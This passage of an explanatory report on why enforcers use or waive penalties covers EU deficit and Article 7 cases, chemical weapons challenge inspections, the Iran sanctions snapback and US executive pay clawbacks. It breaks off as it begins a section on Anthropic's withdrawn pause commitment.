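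He also says that the treatment is unfair, since other states have large deficits too. Ten states are in the procedure. According to EUbusiness' *States urged to act on EU policy priorities and control public finances* (2026), the Commission wants to escalate only the Bulgarian and Hungarian cases and has put the other eight on hold, including those of France, Italy and Belgium. The Commission forecasts that without new measures Belgium and France will each have a deficit of 5.7 percent in 2028, higher than Bulgaria's current deficit. Under the reformed rules, however, compliance depends on how fast a state's net spending grows, and Bulgaria's is growing much faster than allowed. Belgium's is expected to grow by 2.2 percent in 2026, within its ceiling of 2.5 percent. The Commission therefore has a reason for picking Bulgaria other than its size, though fining a small state also carries little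 political risk. Hungary is outside the euro, so it risks losing only its EU funds.

### Breaches and fines

None of the fifteen procedures mentioned so far has yet led to a fine. Five are those against France and Germany in 2003, Spain and Portugal in 2016, and Bulgaria. A June 2026 European Commission report (2026) lists the other ten: Romania's since 2020, seven that began in July 2024, Austria's since 2025 and Finland's since January 2026. The full number of procedures is higher, because many other states went through one after the 2008 financial crisis.

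A stricter count would include only euro-area states that became liable to the fine introduced in 2011 because ministers found they had not taken effective action. That leaves Spain and Portugal, neither of which was fined. This count follows the rule's wording more closely but hides most of the leniency, because the Commission and the ministers control how many such findings are made. When enforcers can decline to find that the conditions for a penalty have been met, how often they use it must also be measured against the underlying conduct.

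Defenders of the leniency argue that it was good economics, because fining a government that is short of money widens its deficit, and forcing quick cuts in a weak economy can deepen a slump. The Commission relied partly on this argument in 2016, but the legal texts weaken it. The decision on Portugal, published on EUR-Lex, finds no severe downturn between 2013 and 2015 and no unusual event outside the government's control, and therefore no exceptional economic circumstances to justify a smaller fine. The Commission's text on Spain, reprinted in the Dutch government's Officiële Bekendmakingen, reaches the same conclusion and notes that fast job creation had helped the budget. The economic argument better explains why Spain got until 2018 to correct its deficit, but ministers could have granted that extra time and still imposed a modest fine.

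The other defence, that the procedure changes budgets without fines, has some merit. Portugal and Spain both met the deadlines they received in 2016. Portugal's deficit was about 2 percent in 2016, and Spain's was 2.5 percent in 2018. In March 2012 the Council voted to suspend €495 million of Hungary's EU funds from January 2013. Hungary adopted new budget measures, and ministers cancelled the suspension in June 2012, so Hungary lost no money. Bulgaria's budget plan for 2027 would slow its spending growth to 2.5 percent.

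It is hard to know how much of this the procedure caused, because economic growth and low interest rates were also shrinking deficits in Spain and Portugal. France was in one procedure from 2009 to 2018 and entered another in 2024, which suggests that the procedure puts little pressure on large states. In a related process, the Commission examines draft national budgets each autumn. Its own review found that governments made only limited corrections after its warning letters, but that the existence of the process encouraged them to keep the rules in mind when drafting. The deficit procedure seems to have a similar effect. It probably changes budgets slightly, especially in smaller states that worry about their funds or their standing with lenders.

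### Article 7 and the ally's veto

Most governments run too large a deficit at some point. Article 7 of the Treaty on European Union deals with a more serious breach, in which a state abandons the EU's basic values, such as democracy and the rule of law. It provides for a warning and a sanction.

To issue the warning, the Council must find a "clear risk of a serious breach". The Commission, the European Parliament or a third of the member states can propose this finding. Adopting it requires the Parliament's consent and the votes of four-fifths of the member states, not counting the accused, or 21 of the other 26.

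Sanctions under Article 7 require the European Council of national leaders to find a "serious and persistent breach". All the leaders except the accused state's must agree, though an abstention does not block the finding. A qualified majority of ministers in the Council can then suspend some of the state's rights, including its vote there.

The Commission started Article 7 proceedings against Poland in December 2017, over laws that had brought the courts under the government's influence. The Parliament started them against Hungary in September 2018, by 448 votes to 197, over the courts, press freedom, corruption and other matters. Each government promised to veto sanctions against the other, which it could do even while facing proceedings itself, because the treaty bars a state from voting only in its own case. Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, had a reason beyond friendship to protect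 Poland. A successful case against it would have shown other leaders that they could do the same to Hungary.

An ally's veto explains why the EU did not sanction Poland or Hungary, but a single ally could not have blocked a warning. The Council held hearings on both countries for years without voting on whether the risk existed. It had no deadline, so nobody had to explain the delay, and governments that supported a warning worried that losing the vote would look like an acquittal. The Commission ended Poland's case in May 2024 by withdrawing its proposal, after voters had replaced the government and the new one had presented a plan to restore judicial independence. By then Hungary had another ally in Slovakia's prime minister, Robert Fico, who had said in January 2024 that he would not let the EU take away Hungary's vote. At the end of 2025, more than seven years after the Parliament's vote,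 the Council had still not voted on Hungary.

### Suspending money instead of votes

The penalties Poland and Hungary did suffer were financial, and no single ally could veto them. In October 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ordered Poland to pay €1 million a day for ignoring an order about its judges. In June 2024 the court fined Hungary €200 million, plus €1 million a day, for disobeying an earlier judgment on asylum seekers. When the two governments did not pay, the Commission deducted the money from their EU funds. It did not need ministers' approval to do this, just as it does not need their approval to fine a company under the EU's AI Act.

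The budget conditionality regulation, adopted in December 2020, lets the Council suspend EU funds when breaches of the rule of law affect the EU's budget, or seriously risk doing so, in a sufficiently direct way. The Commission originally wanted reverse majority voting here too, but governments required an ordinary qualified majority in favour, which made the rule weaker on paper than the one for deficit fines.

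The EU's rule-of-law conditionality regulation took two years to produce a penalty. Hungary and Poland held up the EU's long-term budget until the other leaders agreed that the Commission would not use the regulation before the Court of Justice had ruled on it. The court upheld it in February 2022. The Commission opened a case against Hungary that April, shortly after the country's election, citing problems with public contracts and the prosecution of corruption. In September it proposed suspending 65 percent of the commitments under three funding programmes, worth about €7.5 billion. On December 15 the Council suspended 55 percent, or about €6.3 billion.

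The official reason for the reduction was that Hungary had carried out some of the reforms it had promised. But Hungary was also blocking €18 billion in aid to Ukraine and a minimum tax on large companies, and it lifted both vetoes in the same round of negotiations. A government facing penalties can make enforcement harder if it holds vetoes over other decisions, and Hungary's vetoes probably helped it get the reduction.

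The Council suspended Hungary's funds anyway, and the deficit and Article 7 cases help explain why. Poland, Hungary's only reliable ally, could not block a qualified majority by itself. The Commission had to show a risk to EU money, which is a narrower test than "serious and persistent breach" and did not require it to judge Hungarian democracy. The money also came largely from the governments that were voting, so suspension protected their taxpayers from its misuse. The direct benefit of acting, B in the enforcer's choice, was therefore well above zero.

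The suspension also stayed in force by default. Hungary had to satisfy the Commission to get back the money the Council had frozen, and its right to each year's share expired if it took too long. At the end of 2024 Hungary permanently lost about €1 billion. In December 2023, however, the Commission had released about €10 billion of other funds, withheld under a separate rule, after Hungary changed its laws on the courts. The decision came a day before a summit at which the other leaders needed Orbán not to block membership talks with Ukraine. The European Parliament sued the Commission over the release.

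## Arms control: chemical weapons inspections on demand and the return of sanctions on Iran

Reverse majority voting produced no deficit fines in the European Union because the Commission could settle each case before the vote. Two arms control agreements give no one that power. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any of the 193 member states can demand an inspection of any other. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, any participant could start a process that would bring back United Nations sanctions. Each process continues unless enough other governments vote to stop it. No state has ever demanded such an inspection, but three European governments brought back the sanctions in 2025.

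### Demanding an inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans making, storing and using chemical weapons. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) routinely visit the sites that members have declared, but a cheating government can leave a site off its declaration. *Compliance Mechanisms for Disarmament Treaties* (Dorn and Scott, 2000) gives the example of Iraq, which hid a nuclear weapons programme from inspectors who did not search undeclared sites. The convention provides for challenge inspections to address this problem.

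Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand an inspection of "any facility or location" in another member state. The requester must explain what caused its concern. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection, but only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Stopping it takes three-quarters of all the Council's members, or 31 votes, so the inspection goes ahead if eleven members do nothing. Neither the requester nor the accused state may take part in the decision.

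The accused state has no right to refuse an inspection, and may get as little as 12 hours' notice before the team lands. It can protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, and can wait up to 108 hours after the team's arrival before letting inspectors into the site, although they can monitor the exits in the meantime. The inspection can last up to 84 hours. Afterwards the Executive Council considers whether the accused state broke the convention and whether the requesting state abused its right to ask for an inspection. Members can respond to a breach by suspending some of the offender's rights under the convention.

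### Twenty-nine years without a request

No member had requested a challenge inspection by July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), and no request has come to light since. Nor had any member asked for an "investigation of alleged use", a related procedure for suspected attacks.

States have often accused one another of breaking the convention. The United States has accused Iran and Myanmar of failing to declare past programmes, and Cuba has accused the United States of violations at its Guantánamo Bay base. Syria joined the convention in 2013, and OPCW investigators later found that its air force had continued to use chemical weapons. Ukraine has reported more than 10,000 Russian breaches since 2022, according to the UK government's *Statement to the 110th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*. Russia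 also accuses Ukraine and expects a visit from OPCW experts in 2027, as Fenin reported in *Следствие везли* (2026). The UK government's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* raised reports of chemical weapons use in Sudan. Some of these accusations have much better support than others, but none has led to an inspection on demand.

The OPCW's 2021 *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* called challenge inspections and investigations of alleged use "key deterrent elements of the Convention". They may have discouraged some governments from building secret plants. But they did not stop Syria, and a government thinking about cheating today can see that no one has ever demanded a challenge inspection. In 2025 the OPCW wrote that negotiators had envisaged these procedures in "a different security and political environment".

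Members' preparations suggest that few expect a challenge inspection. The convention requires each state to designate the points of entry where a team would arrive. By May 2025, 142 states had done so, only three more than four years earlier. Twenty had given incomplete information about visas for inspectors, or none at all. The OPCW still trains its staff for the procedure, with workshops, courses and exercises using live chemical agents.

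The convention's members have used its penalties, however. In April 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights, relying on evidence that OPCW investigators had gathered by other means. Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026) reports that they restored those rights in July 2026, after the fall of Bashar al-Assad's government, citing a "significant change in circumstances".

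### Why nobody asks

One reason is that members have found easier ways to establish the facts. A country that suffers a chemical attack can invite the OPCW onto its own territory without the attacker's cooperation or a formal challenge. Britain did this after the 2018 nerve agent poisoning in Salisbury, and Ukraine has done it during its war with Russia. The OPCW has run similar missions in Germany, Iraq, Malaysia and Syria. These missions are a good substitute for identifying which chemical someone used, but a poor one for finding where a government keeps its stocks. Samples from a trench in Ukraine, for example, cannot show what Russia stores in its warehouses.

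Inspectors could search the warehouse in a challenge inspection, but the government requesting it would have to explain why it suspected that site. Its reasons may come from an informant or an intercepted message, and it could lose that source by revealing them. After the failure in Iraq, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, argued that governments had to share relevant intelligence with inspectors, even sensitive satellite intelligence. Dorn and Scott report that the United States did give the agency more intelligence in the case of North Korea. Sharing intelligence confidentially with inspectors is easier than attaching it to a formal request that the accused government will see.

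The inspection may also find nothing. The accused state has several days to clean up, and some equipment for making chemical weapons also has ordinary industrial uses. An inspection that found nothing would give a guilty government something close to an acquittal. The Executive Council would then review whether the requesting state had abused its right to request an inspection, and that state might have to pay some of the costs.

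A government that requests a challenge inspection may also face one in return. Something similar happened with written questions after the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned. In October 2021, 45 countries questioned Russia about the case under the convention's milder clarification procedure, which requires an answer within ten days. Russia responded by putting its own questions to Britain, France, Germany and Sweden. Opening a defence laboratory to foreign inspectors is a greater sacrifice than answering questions, and the countries with the best intelligence about others' weapons tend to have many secret sites of their own.

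These costs, C in the enforcer's choice, all fall on the requester, so each government would rather another one asked.

A government may also prefer to act without an inspection. On April 14, 2018, a week after a chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma, the United States, Britain and France launched air strikes on sites they linked to Syria's chemical weapons. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested an inspection instead. A request would have been easier to defend in law, but it may not have helped them. OPCW inspectors had visited one of the targets, the Barzah research centre, the year before and seen no prohibited activity. Another clean report would have made it harder to justify any response.

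### A veto turned around

On July 20, 2015, the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2231, which endorsed the nuclear deal between Iran and China, France, Germany, Russia, Britain and the United States. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the Council lifted the sanctions it had imposed in earlier resolutions. This posed a difficulty for the American negotiators, because restoring the sanctions if Iran broke the deal would normally require a new resolution, which Russia or China could veto.

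Sievers and Daws (2020), in *Action initiated by three European countries on Iran’s nuclear programme*, explain how the "snapback" got around this:

1. A state participating in the deal notifies the Council of what it believes is "significant non-performance" by Iran. This starts a 30-day clock.
2. The Council must vote on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If no member has proposed one within ten days, the Council's president must do so.
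3. If the Council has not adopted the resolution by the end of the 30 days, the old sanctions return.

A permanent member that wants the sanctions back can therefore veto the resolution that would keep them lifted. The sanctions also return if that resolution fails to win the usual nine votes out of fifteen. The resolution that created the snapback also set it to expire on October 18, 2025.

The United States was the first to try to use the snapback, two years after President Trump withdrew from the deal in May 2018. Iran had begun openly exceeding the deal's limits in 2019. An international arms embargo on Iran was due to expire in October 2020, one of several expiry dates that FDD (2020), a Washington think tank, listed that July. In August the Council rejected an American proposal to extend the embargo, and only the Dominican Republic voted with the United States. On August 20 the United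 States notified the Council that Iran was not meeting its commitments under the deal.

The Trump administration argued that Resolution 2231 named the United States as a participant, and that leaving the deal had not changed the resolution's text. Thirteen of the other fourteen Council members disagreed, including Britain, France and Germany. The Council's president declined to act on the notice, and no vote followed. When the 30 days ran out, the United States announced that the sanctions were back, but almost every other government ignored the announcement. The Biden administration withdrew the claim in February 2021. One government could start the snapback alone, but the others still had to accept that it was entitled to do so.

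Britain, France and Germany had that standing, but for years they chose not to use it. In January 2020 they referred Iran's breaches to the deal's dispute procedure, which gave the parties 15 days to resolve the matter. Later that month they helped extend the time limit without setting a new one, because they still hoped to save the deal.

Britain, France and Germany invoked the snapback on August 28, 2025. They had offered to support a delay if Iran readmitted nuclear inspectors, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States, but the two sides did not agree. On September 19, the Security Council resolution to keep the sanctions lifted received four of the nine votes it needed. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay also got four votes a week later. The sanctions returned on the evening of September 27 in New York. The Arms Control Association's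 *UN Security Council Resolutions on Iran* dates their return to September 28 because it was then midnight Greenwich Mean Time.

The resolution to keep the sanctions lifted had too little support to pass, even without a veto. The rule that sanctions would return unless the Council voted otherwise still determined the outcome, because Russia and China would certainly have vetoed an ordinary resolution to restore them.

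Russia, China and Iran rejected the result, and the United Nations' *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)* (2025) sets out their objections. Iran and Russia said that the three European states had failed to keep their own promises under the deal and so could not enforce it. Russia added that the participants had never agreed to activate the dispute procedure. China said that a snapback would undermine diplomacy. The Europeans replied that they had followed the resolution "to the letter".

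The Europeans have the better case on the wording. The snapback provision requires only notice from a participant that believes Iran is in serious breach, and they were participants. The complaint about their own conduct is stronger as a point about fairness, because the United States left the deal first and European governments did little to deliver the trade Iran had expected. But the UN Secretariat treated the sanctions as restored and notified member states, which it had not done in 2020.

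### Evidence, cost and a closing date

Both procedures let one state act and put the burden on anyone who wants to stop it, so the default rule does not explain why governments used only one of them. One difference was the available evidence. Dorn and Scott observe that states have very rarely violated disarmament treaties openly. Iran was an exception, because it announced its steps and described them as a lawful response to the American withdrawal. The IAEA found that Iran had enriched uranium up to 60 percent, against a limit of 3.67 percent, and that its stockpile was nearly fifty times the permitted 202.8 kilograms. The Europeans could cite those figures without revealing any intelligence. They also knew what would happen at the end of the 30 days, whereas a state that demands a challenge inspection does not know what the inspectors will find.

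The Europeans probably also had less to lose by acting. The three countries shared the blame, and Iran had no equivalent procedure to use against them. American sanctions had already ended most of their trade with Iran. The main damage was to diplomacy. On September 9, 2025, Iran and the IAEA had agreed in Cairo on arrangements for resuming inspections. Iranian officials warned that a snapback would end the agreement, and they treated it as void after the sanctions returned.

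Neither of these differences explains the timing. Iran had been in open breach for six years, and the evidence was already clear by 2021. The expiry date explains it better. An enforcer that can act later gives something up by acting now, because it uses up a threat it could have kept for bargaining. If W is the value of keeping the threat, the enforcer acts only if

F + B − C > W

Suppose restoring sanctions would be worth 10 units to a government after costs, and holding the threat for another year (W) would be worth 15. The government waits, and makes the same choice each year until the power is about to expire. W then falls to zero, and the government acts. If restoring sanctions would instead leave it 10 units worse off, it lets the power lapse. An expiry date can therefore lead an enforcer to act if it would benefit from acting but has been better off waiting, though not if acting would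 leave it worse off.

The dates fit the explanation that governments use an enforcement right when it is about to expire. The Europeans gave notice 51 days before the snapback expired, so the 30-day process would end with 21 days to spare. The Security Council would also vote before Russia took over its presidency in October. The American attempt to use the snapback in 2020 came 59 days before the arms embargo expired. These are only two cases, and other things had changed by August 2025. Israel and the United States had bombed Iran's nuclear sites that June, and Iran had since kept inspectors away from them. Still, the Europeans tied their offer of a delay to the approaching deadline. The right to demand a challenge inspection never expires, so a government that is unsure can always put off using it.

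The expiry date also had drawbacks. It did not make enforcement prompt, since Iran exceeded its limits for six years before the sanctions returned. The Europeans used the clause in one case out of one if the breach counts as a single episode, but in only one out of seven if each calendar year from 2019 to 2025 counts separately. A known deadline also lets the target work out how long it needs to stall, and the six-month delay that Russia and China proposed would have given Iran more time. Iran's allies later used the date in their arguments too. In a joint letter on October 18, 2025, China, Iran and Russia declared that Resolution 2231 had ended and that the Council had finished considering the Iranian nuclear issue.

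### Sanctions without compliance

The reversed veto applied to the return of the sanctions, but not to the decisions needed to enforce them. The restored resolutions provided for a panel of independent experts to report on violations. Appointing its members required consensus in the Council, and *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran* (Nichols, 2026) reports that the Council could not agree on anyone for a year. On September 17, 2026, eleven members voted to extend the panel's mandate, two abstained, and Russia and China vetoed the extension. Russia argued that there was no legal basis even for holding the meeting, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026).

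The sanctions remain in effect, according to Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026). They freeze Iranian assets abroad, ban arms deals and penalise work on ballistic missiles. France is considering how to enforce them without the panel, and one option is a monitoring team run by a group of willing countries, like the one that replaced the UN experts on North Korea after a Russian veto in 2024. Such a team can publish evidence, but it cannot make Russia or China apply sanctions they consider void, and China has been the main buyer of Iran's oil.

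Iran has not returned to compliance. The IAEA has said that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, a short technical step from the 90 percent used in weapons. Since June 2025 the agency has been unable to verify what became of that uranium. In November 2026 it reported that it did not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan or whether the plant contained nuclear material (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). Its only inspections in Iran in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power station (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

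The snapback is not to blame for all of this. Inspectors lost access to the bombed sites before the Europeans acted, and a new war that began on February 28, 2026 brought further strikes on nuclear facilities, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). But the sanctions were unlikely to change much by themselves. Iran had already lived under heavy American sanctions for seven years, so the UN measures added less than they would have in 2015, and Iran's most important partners refused to recognise them. Once the Europeans had used the snapback, they could also no longer threaten to use it. In September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council again, as Massoud (2026) reports in *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*. Any new UN sanctions would need an ordinary resolution, which Russia and China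 can veto.

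## Company codes: recovering executives' pay after misconduct

A clawback is a rule under which a company recovers pay from its executives, usually after correcting its accounts or discovering misconduct. Unlike most of the sanctions described so far, a clawback brings in money, so B, the direct benefit of enforcing, can easily exceed C. Yet American boards often let executives keep pay they could have reclaimed. Congress responded with laws in 2002 and 2010, and since late 2023 companies listed on US stock exchanges have had to recover some pay whether their directors want to or not.

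### When the board decides

Many companies adopted clawbacks before the law required them. By 2012, 86.5 percent of the Fortune 100 had one, according to Fortune's *Executive pay clawbacks* (2012). But most policies left recovery to directors' discretion. In *Excess-Pay* (2011), the legal scholars Jesse Fried and Nitzan Shilon examined S&P 500 companies' policies on "excess pay", meaning pay that executives received only because the figures behind it were wrong. Nearly half the companies had no such policy. Of the clear policies, 81 percent let directors decide whether to recover the money, and most of the others allowed recovery only after a finding of misconduct. Fewer than 2 percent of the companies had a firm duty to recover excess pay.

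Fried (2011) wrote in *Excess-Pay Clawbacks* that directors "frequently use their discretion" to let executives keep excess pay. How often this happened is hard to measure, because companies had to discuss such decisions in their filings only if the decisions were material. A company could therefore correct its published accounts, which is called a restatement, without recovering any pay or explaining why it hadn't.

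A clawback benefits all shareholders, but much of the burden of pursuing it falls on the directors. Suppose a company has 100 million shares and a director owns 20,000 of them. If the company recovers $5 million, the director's shares gain about $1,000 in value, but the director may face months of litigation against a colleague. Because the directors approved the bonus and oversaw the accounts, the executive's lawyers will ask them in court what they knew, and reporters will publish the answers. A board may also fear a revolt by staff or investors loyal to the executive, like the one OpenAI's directors faced after dismissing their chief executive in 2023.

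The economist Dean Baker's blunter explanation is that boards are allied with the chief executive. That is probably true of many boards, but even a director without that loyalty would have little to gain by suing.

### From misconduct to no fault

Section 304 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, was the first attempt to take the decision to recover pay away from directors. When misconduct leads a company to restate its accounts, its chief executive and chief financial officer must repay any bonus, incentive pay or share awards they received in the 12 months after the faulty figures were first published, plus any profit from selling the company's shares in that period. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, can exempt anyone "as it deems necessary and appropriate", according to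 FindLaw's *15 U.S.C. § 7243*.

Federal appeals courts later held that shareholders could not sue under Section 304, which left enforcement to the SEC. The agency took more than five years to reach its first settlement with an individual under the section, a $468 million agreement in December 2007 with William McGuire, the former head of the insurer UnitedHealth, over backdated stock options. In 2009 the SEC sued Maynard Jenkins, the former head of the car-parts retailer CSK Auto, without accusing him of any wrongdoing, and he later settled for $2.8 million. OpenJurist's *15 U.S.C. § 7243* lists 35 court decisions applying the section, but the count is a poor measure of use because it can include failed private lawsuits and miss settlements. The slow start is less surprising given that the SEC had to show misconduct, had other penalties available, and could recover pay only for the company.

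Section 954 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law that followed the financial crisis, gave the duty to companies and dropped the need for misconduct. It told the SEC to write the detailed rule, which took until October 2022. In the SEC's *Listing Standards for Recovery of Erroneously Awarded Compensation* (2022), the agency reasoned that executives should not keep pay that correct accounts would never have given them, and that companies' discretion "generally should be limited". Its Rule 10D-1 works as follows:

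1. A company concludes that it must restate its accounts. The error may be material to the old accounts (a "Big R" restatement), or it may be a smaller one that would materially distort the current year's accounts if the company corrected it there or left it alone (a "little r" restatement).
2. The company recalculates the incentive pay that its current and former executive officers received over the previous three financial years.
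3. It recovers the difference "reasonably promptly", even from executives who had nothing to do with the error.

A chief executive whose bonus is 1 percent of profit receives $4 million when the company reports a profit of $400 million. If the company later restates the profit as $340 million, the executive must repay $600,000, including any part already paid in tax.

The SEC's 2023 guide to the rule lists only three exceptions. A company can stop pursuing the money if hiring outsiders to enforce the policy would cost more than the sum at stake, but only after a documented attempt to recover it. The other two exceptions apply when recovery would conflict with older foreign laws or with the tax rules for retirement plans. A company may not compensate executives for what they repay, and a stock exchange can delist a company that does not follow its own policy. The exchanges' standards took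 effect on October 2, 2023, and companies had until December 1 to adopt policies, according to the pay consultancy FW Cook.

The SEC had considered and rejected a softer version. Commissioner Daniel Gallagher dissented from the 2015 proposal partly because it did not let boards decide whether to pursue a clawback or settle for less, according to The Race to the Bottom's *Clawbacks, Fiduciary Duties, and Block-Tagging (Part 2)*. Such discretion can save shareholders from an expensive fight over a doubtful claim, but boards had already had it for years. A firm duty also makes recovery easier for directors personally, because they can tell a colleague that the law requires it.

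Delisting is a less convincing part of the design. It would hurt the shareholders the rule is supposed to protect, so an exchange has good reason to avoid it.

### What companies have recovered

Companies must tick one box on the cover of their annual report if the report corrects an error in earlier accounts, and a second if the correction required them to check whether executives owed the company money. Olga Usvyatsky, who writes the newsletter Deep Quarry, counts the ticked boxes and the resulting clawbacks. The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from National Law Review's *SEC Compensation Recovery Rule* (2026), and those for the first half of 2026 from Ervine (2026), in *Clawbacks*.

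| Period | Error corrections | Recovery analyses | Clawbacks | Clawbacks as a share of analyses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 289 | 53 | 2 | 4% |
| 2025 | 235 | 90 | 8 | 9% |
| January to June 2026 | 142 | 57 | 4 | 7% |

The 14 clawbacks amount to 7 percent of the 200 analyses and 2 percent of the 666 error corrections. Neither figure measures how often companies recovered pay that was owed, because an executive owes nothing unless the error raised his or her pay. Woodruff Sawyer, an insurance broker, points out that a restatement may not affect the measures that determine bonuses. Timing also kept the early numbers down. Cooley's *Form 10-K* explains that companies that found errors in early 2024 may not yet have paid their 2023 bonuses, so they could correct the amounts before paying them. If every company calculated honestly, the recovery rate when pay was owed could be close to 100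 percent.

However, the companies do the calculating themselves, and some do not appear to understand the rule. In the first half of 2026, 85 companies corrected an error without reporting a recovery analysis. Ervine was surprised, since few situations should lead to this, and suggested that voluntary restatements might be more common than expected. According to the law firm Cooley (2024), an SEC accountant warned companies in 2024 that they must tick the second box even if no executive had received incentive pay, because reaching that conclusion requires an analysis.

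A company that finds nothing to recover must currently explain why, which gives outsiders some way to check that conclusion. On November 13, 2026, the SEC (2026) proposed broadly reducing what companies must disclose about pay. According to Ervine's *One-Time Awards* (2026), the proposal would remove this requirement and both checkboxes on the annual report's cover. Rule 10D-1 would not change. Investors could still learn of clawbacks, but they would lose much of the information they need to judge whether there should have been more.

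The rule itself also has opponents. Latham & Watkins' *Is the SEC Clawback Rule Unlawful* (2025) argues that Congress authorised a much narrower one.

### Avoiding the trigger

Rule 10D-1 removed most of the board's power to excuse executives from repaying, but the company still has some say over whether they owe anything. If the company judges an error too small to matter, it can correct the error in the current year's accounts without a restatement, and the rule does not apply. The European Commission is in a similar position under the deficit rules, where most of the leniency comes before the formal trigger.

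The number of companies reporting corrections fell by 19 percent in 2025, which could mean better accounts or greater reluctance to admit mistakes. National Law Review attributes part of the fall, though probably not all of it, to an unusually high number of corrections in 2024, after the SEC sanctioned the audit firm BF Borgers and its clients had to hire new auditors.

Research on the older, voluntary policies gives some reason to suspect that executives try to avoid clawbacks. In an experiment published in 2015, Jonathan Pyzoha asked financial executives whether they would agree to correct past accounts when a clawback applied. Those with more incentive pay at stake were less willing, although a high-quality auditor reduced the effect. The same year, Lilian Chan and colleagues compared companies that had adopted clawbacks with similar companies that had not. The adopters relied less on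 accounting adjustments to improve their profits but more on business decisions such as cutting research spending, which a restatement would not reverse. Auditors have more reason to resist a refusal to correct the accounts than a cut to the research budget, since the cut breaks no accounting rule.

Companies can also reduce what they might have to recover by changing the form of pay. The rule covers pay that depends on financial results or the share price, but not salaries or shares that an executive receives just for staying in the job. Moving pay into these forms would, however, weaken the link between pay and performance that shareholders usually want. The counts of ticked boxes cannot show how many companies have done this.

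### Wells Fargo

The directors of Wells Fargo used their discretion to take pay from two of the bank's most senior executives. On September 8, 2016, federal regulators and the city of Los Angeles announced $185 million in penalties because employees, under pressure to meet sales targets, had opened as many as two million accounts without customers' permission. The board announced no pay cuts that day. On September 20, senators of both parties attacked the chief executive, John Stumpf, at a televised hearing. A week later, the independent directors cancelled about $41 million of his unvested shares and $19 million of those held by Carrie Tolstedt, who had run the branch business. In April 2017, after an investigation by outside lawyers, they took back another $28 million from Stumpf and cancelled about $47 million of Tolstedt's stock options.

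The directors had earlier warnings. The Los Angeles Times had described the sales pressure in 2013, and the city had sued the bank in 2015. According to the directors' own report, managers had played down the problem, and the board learned only in September 2016 that the bank had dismissed about 5,300 people over it. That may explain some of the delay, but the timing suggests outside pressure mattered too. The hearing made it harder for directors to do nothing. The second round of penalties came about two weeks before shareholders voted on whether to keep the directors, several of whom won only narrowly.

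The pay was also unusually easy to take. Of the roughly $135 million, only the $28 million, about a fifth, had already reached an executive. The bank held the rest as unvested shares or unused options and could cancel them. An executive who wanted that money would have had to sue the bank, whereas in a clawback the company usually has to pursue the executive.

Rule 10D-1 would not have required Wells Fargo to recover any of this pay. The false accounts earned too little to distort the bank's results, so it never restated them. Recovery for misconduct that doesn't lead to a restatement still depends largely on voluntary policies. FW Cook reports that some companies responded to high-profile corporate incidents by giving their boards the power to recover pay in such cases.

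### Enron's waivers

Enron's directors suspended a conflict-of-interest rule in advance, which goes further than failing to apply it. The energy company's code of conduct barred employees from holding a stake in a business that dealt with Enron, unless the chairman decided that this would not harm the company. In June 1999 the board let the chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, run a partnership called LJM, which would trade with Enron. It approved a second partnership that October and a third a year later.

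The board reasoned that the partnerships would buy assets from Enron quickly and that controls would contain the conflict of interest. Enron's chief accounting officer and chief risk officer were to approve each deal, and a board committee would review the deals every year. But Fastow was on both sides of the deals, and Enron employees who negotiated against his partnerships could depend on him for their pay and promotion. The directors did not find out how much he had earned from the partnerships until October 2001, when he put it at about $45 million. Enron restated several years of profits the next month and filed for bankruptcy in December.

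A waiver is harder to detect in the record than a refusal to enforce. Once the board had approved Fastow's role, he was no longer breaking the code by running the partnerships, so a count of breaches and penalties would show nothing wrong. The waivers' stated purpose was reasonable, since some conflicts of interest benefit a company and a code with no exceptions would block them. The arrangement was weak because the directors relied on Fastow's colleagues to police the exception they had granted him.

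After Enron collapsed, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and new exchange rules left boards free to waive their codes of ethics but required companies to disclose the waivers. Under the New York Stock Exchange's rules, only the board or one of its committees can grant a waiver to a senior executive, and the company must tell shareholders within four business days. The SEC's disclosure rules also cover an "implicit waiver", when a company learns that one of its top officers has materially departed from the code and doesn't act within a reasonable time. Companies therefore have to report such failures to enforce their codes, although they decide what counts as material and how much time is reasonable.

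## Anthropic's pause commitment, 2023 to 2026

In September 2023 Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, promised to stop building more powerful models whenever its safety measures fell behind. It withdrew the promise in February 2026 without ever having applied it. Unlike a board deciding whether to recover someone else's bonus, Anthropic would have had to enforce this clause against itself.

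The pause commitment was part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework that an AI developer published. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a 2026 commentary by Williams and Freund from the research group GovAI.

### If-then commitments and AI Safety Levels

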